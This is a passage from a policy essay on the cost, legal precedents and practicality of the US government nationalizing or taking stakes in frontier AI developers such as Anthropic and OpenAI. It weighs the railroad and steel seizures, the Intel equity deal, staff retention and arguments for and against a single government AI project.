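A new owner would also inherit the companies' contracts. Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations had reached $900.9 billion by November 10, with $451.6 billion of that due before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). For OpenAI, the table uses the September figure of $750 billion. The last row divides by the roughly $1.9 trillion in discretionary spending that Congress appropriates each year.

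| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value of the shares | about $2.2 trillion | $1.25 trillion | about $3.4 trillion |
| Compute commitments | $0.9 trillion | about $0.75 trillion | about $1.65 trillion |
| Total | about $3.1 trillion | about $2 trillion | about $5.1 trillion |
| Total in years of discretionary spending | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.7 |

The commitments in the total wouldn't add to the compensation the government would owe shareholders, because investors already allow for a company's bills when they price its shares. The government would pay for the commitments over many years and get computing in return. It would also get Anthropic's cash reserves, which probably exceed $200 billion.

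Still, the shares alone would cost almost two years of discretionary spending. The government could pay with Treasury bonds instead of cash, but 4 percent interest on $3.4 trillion of bonds would be $136 billion a year. That is more than a program would spend annually today at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, and none of the interest would pay for new chips.

Most of the chips the companies use wouldn't come with them either, because Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute. Anthropic has committed at least $276.2 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft alone (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). The government would be paying mainly for models, research knowledge, customers and the right to use other companies' machines. To own the machines as well, it would have to compensate the cloud providers. At about $41 billion a gigawatt, $3.4 trillion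 would build more than 80 gigawatts of new AI campuses, several times what OpenAI expects to have next year. But nobody could supply the chips and power for them quickly.

Google DeepMind and xAI would be harder to price because they belong to Alphabet and SpaceX, which have other large businesses. Officials would have to separate each research division from its parent company and argue in court about its value. SpaceX was worth $1.77 trillion when it sold shares in June, but much of that value came from rockets and satellites.

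A crash would make a takeover far cheaper. Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose waiting for one and then aligning the models to democratic values instead of corporate profits. The government did something similar in 2009, when it took about 61 percent of General Motors during the company's bankruptcy, in a rescue that cost around $50 billion. Bankruptcy also lets a company escape contracts it can't afford, so a buyer might not inherit all of the compute commitments. But Anthropic's share price has risen since they wrote in August, and a government that thinks AI is urgent can't rely on a crash.

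### The railroads and the steel mills

The closest American precedent for a forced merger is the takeover of the railroads in the First World War. In 1916 Congress authorized the president to take control of transport systems in wartime. Woodrow Wilson did so in December 1917, after competing railroads had let freight cars pile up near the Atlantic ports. A new federal agency pooled the companies' cars, tracks and terminals, and the congestion eased during 1918.

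When the US government took over the railroads in December 1917, it rented them rather than buying them. The rent was about $900 million a year, roughly the railroads' average operating income over the three years to June 1917. Congress did not set that formula until March 1918. Most of the managers and workers stayed, and the owners got their lines back in March 1920. The government lost more than $1 billion because wages and other costs had risen faster than freight and passenger rates.

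For AI, renting looks more practical than buying, because the government would get temporary control of the research and compute without first raising trillions of dollars. But the rent would be harder to set than it was for the railroads, which had steady profits. Anthropic has been losing money, so the railroad formula would give its owners little or nothing, and they would certainly challenge it in court. If judges allowed the owners of Anthropic and OpenAI even a 5 percent annual return on market value, the rent would be about $170 billion a year.

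The government could also have to pay for customers the companies lost. During the Second World War, the Army took over an Omaha laundry for more than three years, leaving the company with no plant to serve its customers. In 1949 the Supreme Court ruled that the government's compensation should cover the lost customers as well as the use of the building and machines. A federal project that interrupted business customers' access to Claude or ChatGPT could face similar but much larger claims.

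The steel case shows that the courts can block a president who takes over companies without Congress's approval. On April 8, 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies kept operating under their own managers, so this was a milder intervention than any AI merger would be. On June 2, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that Truman had no power to do it. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its weakest when he acts against the will of Congress.

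Truman's government could have tried using a requisition power in the original Defense Production Act, but its lawyers considered the procedure too slow. Congress let that power expire in 1953. The Act's remaining powers are a weaker basis for taking over a company. A few other laws allow the government to seize plants whose owners refuse military orders, but Congress wrote them with factories in mind.

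A president who wants to take over an AI developer lawfully therefore needs a new act of Congress, or at least a court willing to stretch the meaning of an existing one. The act wouldn't necessarily need its own appropriation. If Congress authorizes a taking without funding it, the owners can sue for compensation, and the Treasury can normally pay the judgment from a permanent fund. Much of the cost could then fall in the years after the takeover.

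An unlawful order could still do a lot of damage before a court stopped it. The steel seizure lasted almost eight weeks, and Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic lasted four. In eight weeks, officials could copy an AI company's model weights and key employees could resign, and a court could not fully undo either.

### Part ownership, from Intel to OpenAI

The Trump administration has taken smaller stakes in companies fairly routinely. In August 2025 the government agreed to take 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share. The money came from grants Congress had already funded to support American chip production, so the administration didn't need a new appropriation. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

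Intel had agreed to the deal, needed capital, and was due to receive the grants. Little of this applies to Anthropic, which has more money than it can immediately spend. At the early December share price, $8.9 billion would buy about 0.4 percent of the company, and a stake of 9.9 percent would cost about $214 billion.

Even a small stake can bring influence if it comes with special rights. The government holds a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto certain decisions. Officials used that veto to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, according to the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A golden share in an AI developer could include a veto over releasing a model or moving research abroad. That would help the government steer the company, but wouldn't give the government a better model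 than the company chose to build.

The number of companies the government partly owns depends on what counts as ownership. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate of 20 from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. That estimate is contested and includes companies in which the government holds golden shares or rights to buy stock later.

The proposals for AI companies go further than the Intel deal. In one, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund, though Tech Times reported that Anthropic was staying out of it. Senator Sanders proposes a tax that would collect half the companies' stock. At current prices, that half would be worth about $1.7 trillion for OpenAI and Anthropic together. Courts give Congress broad power to tax, but shareholders would surely argue that a tax of half the stock in a few companies amounted to a taking.

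Opinion on public ownership of AI companies doesn't follow party lines. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, called the Sanders plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization while Trump was considering public stakes (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Michael Bloomberg attacked Trump's version in July (Roytburg, 2026, *Mike Bloomberg warns Trump’s AI ownership plan would make ‘George Orwell blush’*). The left is divided too. The socialist magazine Jacobin published both *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026), which calls for a public stake of more than half, and *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026), which argues that public ownership wouldn't change a technology designed to cheapen labor.

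Fortune (2026) made the more practical objection in June that a government stake in companies burning tens of billions of dollars a year amounts to a bailout. This is less convincing for Anthropic now, since its revenue has grown quickly and investors have just put more than $90 billion into it. But buying new shares would still be a problem for a government that wanted to slow or overtake a company, because the money would go to that company and help it build its next model faster.

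### What would survive a takeover

The government can take a company's property, but the Constitution's ban on involuntary servitude means it can't force the employees to stay. Employees can use their freedom to leave to resist a change in leadership, as OpenAI's did in November 2023. After the board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and the board reinstated him within five days.

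Those employees had a job offer from a company with plenty of compute. If the government took over all the large American developers at once, or monopolized the biggest training runs, researchers who left would have few places to do the same work, so more staff would stay than if it took over a single company. Some of the best would probably still leave, because they have the most savings and can most easily raise money to start their own companies.

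Just compensation would make it harder to keep staff, because paying market value for employees' shares would make hundreds of people rich enough to retire just when the government most needed them. Private buyers usually replace unvested stock with payments that depend on staying, and the government could do the same. Anthropic's 1.03 billion restricted stock units would be worth about $123 billion at the early December price. Spread over four years, that is about $31 billion a year, slightly more than the company spends on research compute. Paying it would be much easier if the staff stayed with a contractor instead of becoming civil servants.

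Pay isn't every employee's main concern. More than a thousand employees of frontier companies have asked the government to help slow the field down, and some might prefer a cautious public project to a commercial race. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic this fall because the leading developers were "gambling with our lives." Others would leave at once if the project were mainly for weapons. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that a merger led by the Defense Department would lose more staff than one led by a civilian agency.

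A citizenship requirement would remove the foreign researchers, even those who wanted to stay. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, where US law can't give the US government control of staff or offices. An allied partnership has a practical advantage here, because Britain could take part instead of losing its largest AI laboratory to an American project.

A takeover could also drive away customers, who, as Kahn notes, can leave at any time. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, and its revenue would be $68 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. If half the customers left, taxpayers would have to pay about $34 billion a year to replace the lost revenue, more than two thirds of the Energy Department's appropriation. Foreign companies and governments would have the most reason to leave, since many wouldn't want to send confidential data to a system the US government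 owned.

If the government stopped serving customers to free all the chips for research, it would have to pay nearly all the costs itself and would destroy part of the business it had just bought at market value.

Foreign investors complicate the deal further. GIC, the Singaporean fund, holds shares in Anthropic, and the trade agreement between the United States and Singapore promises investors compensation for expropriation, which they can seek through arbitration. GIC would probably be paid either way, but other foreign funds might stop investing in American AI companies that the government hadn't yet taken over. Some of the compute is also abroad. OpenAI's partners have been building a large data center in Abu Dhabi, and the American government could use it only if its owners and the Emirati authorities agreed.

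### The case for a single project

Ackerman, a national security journalist, argues that AI is a weapon of mass destruction and that a handful of wealthy executives shouldn't control it. A bill that Anthropic supports would let regulators block models that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman reads this as permission to cause any lesser harm, but other laws would still apply. Ackerman's broader and stronger complaint is that the public can't see inside the companies, and so can't tell whether their employees' warnings of extinction are sincere or a way to raise money.

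Security is a more specific argument for a single government project. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that stopping a determined foreign government from stealing model weights may be impossible without state help. A single project would have fewer sites to guard than several competing companies, and its managers could delay a risky training run without worrying that another American company would go ahead.

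That only helps if the managers are willing to delay. A public owner would be responsible for both the model's success and its safety, and no outside regulator would have much power over it. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore recommends a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject new training runs. The proposal also includes formal checkpoints, at which staff must show that continuing is safe, and a protected channel for employees who disagree. Urgent warnings would go through a system like CRITIC, which the intelligence agencies set up in 1959 and which cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

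These are sensible protections, but Congress would have to write them into law before the project became too important to interrupt. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AI and warns that a careless project could be worse for national security than the current arrangement.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are more pessimistic. They compare a US national project with continued light regulation. They judge that a national project would lower the risk of misuse from high to low, because fewer people could get hold of the most dangerous models, but would raise the risks of war and of lasting authoritarian control from medium to high. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases. These ratings are based on judgment rather than measurement, and Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research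 Institute, which wants an international halt to frontier development. Still, they point to a weakness in the security argument, since guarding the weights better does not make the model itself safe.

### The case against, and the question of speed

In the R Street Institute article, Adam Thierer opposes both outright government ownership and "soft" nationalization through equity stakes. He argues that officials would start choosing which companies and technical ideas deserved support, and that companies would then compete for political favor. His best historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to run it, found it so protective of the existing airlines that he helped to abolish it. Thierer also worries that a government with a stake in AI companies would pressure them over what their models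 say. He would prefer broad taxes and general regulation.

Anthropic is good evidence for part of this argument. It is only five years old, but its models have overtaken Google's on some important measures. If the government had merged the leading developers in 2020, Anthropic's founders would probably have spent those years inside the merged project, and nobody would have tested their approach against it. But a new company could hardly repeat this now without many billions of dollars, and Belfield expects frontier training to become too expensive for all but the largest companies and states. A market with five serious competitors also has less variety to lose than the one Thierer describes.

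Each side also relies on a claim about speed. Thierer expects government control to slow American AI and let other countries catch up. His objection is strong if progress depends on new companies and ideas over the next ten or twenty years. It is weaker if the most important advances come within two or three years from more compute and automated research at existing companies, since pooling their chips might then speed up those advances.

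The security case for a single government project depends on AI becoming decisive soon, because otherwise Congress would have time to try ordinary regulation first. It also depends on a quick takeover. The merged teams would have to combine different chips, software and research plans while lawyers argued over ownership. If this stopped serious research for six months, the project would lose about half of the year it gained by pooling compute. If Chinese developers are only 90 days behind, they could take the lead before the merged project had trained its first model.

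Ackerman's argument depends on AI being dangerous soon, but not on the government building it faster. A takeover could even slow development, since a government that owned all the leading developers could stop them without waiting for competitors to agree. But a government that had just spent $3.4 trillion on two AI companies would be under great pressure to show results. A law restricting large training runs would slow development without the purchase, and could also apply to Google and Meta.
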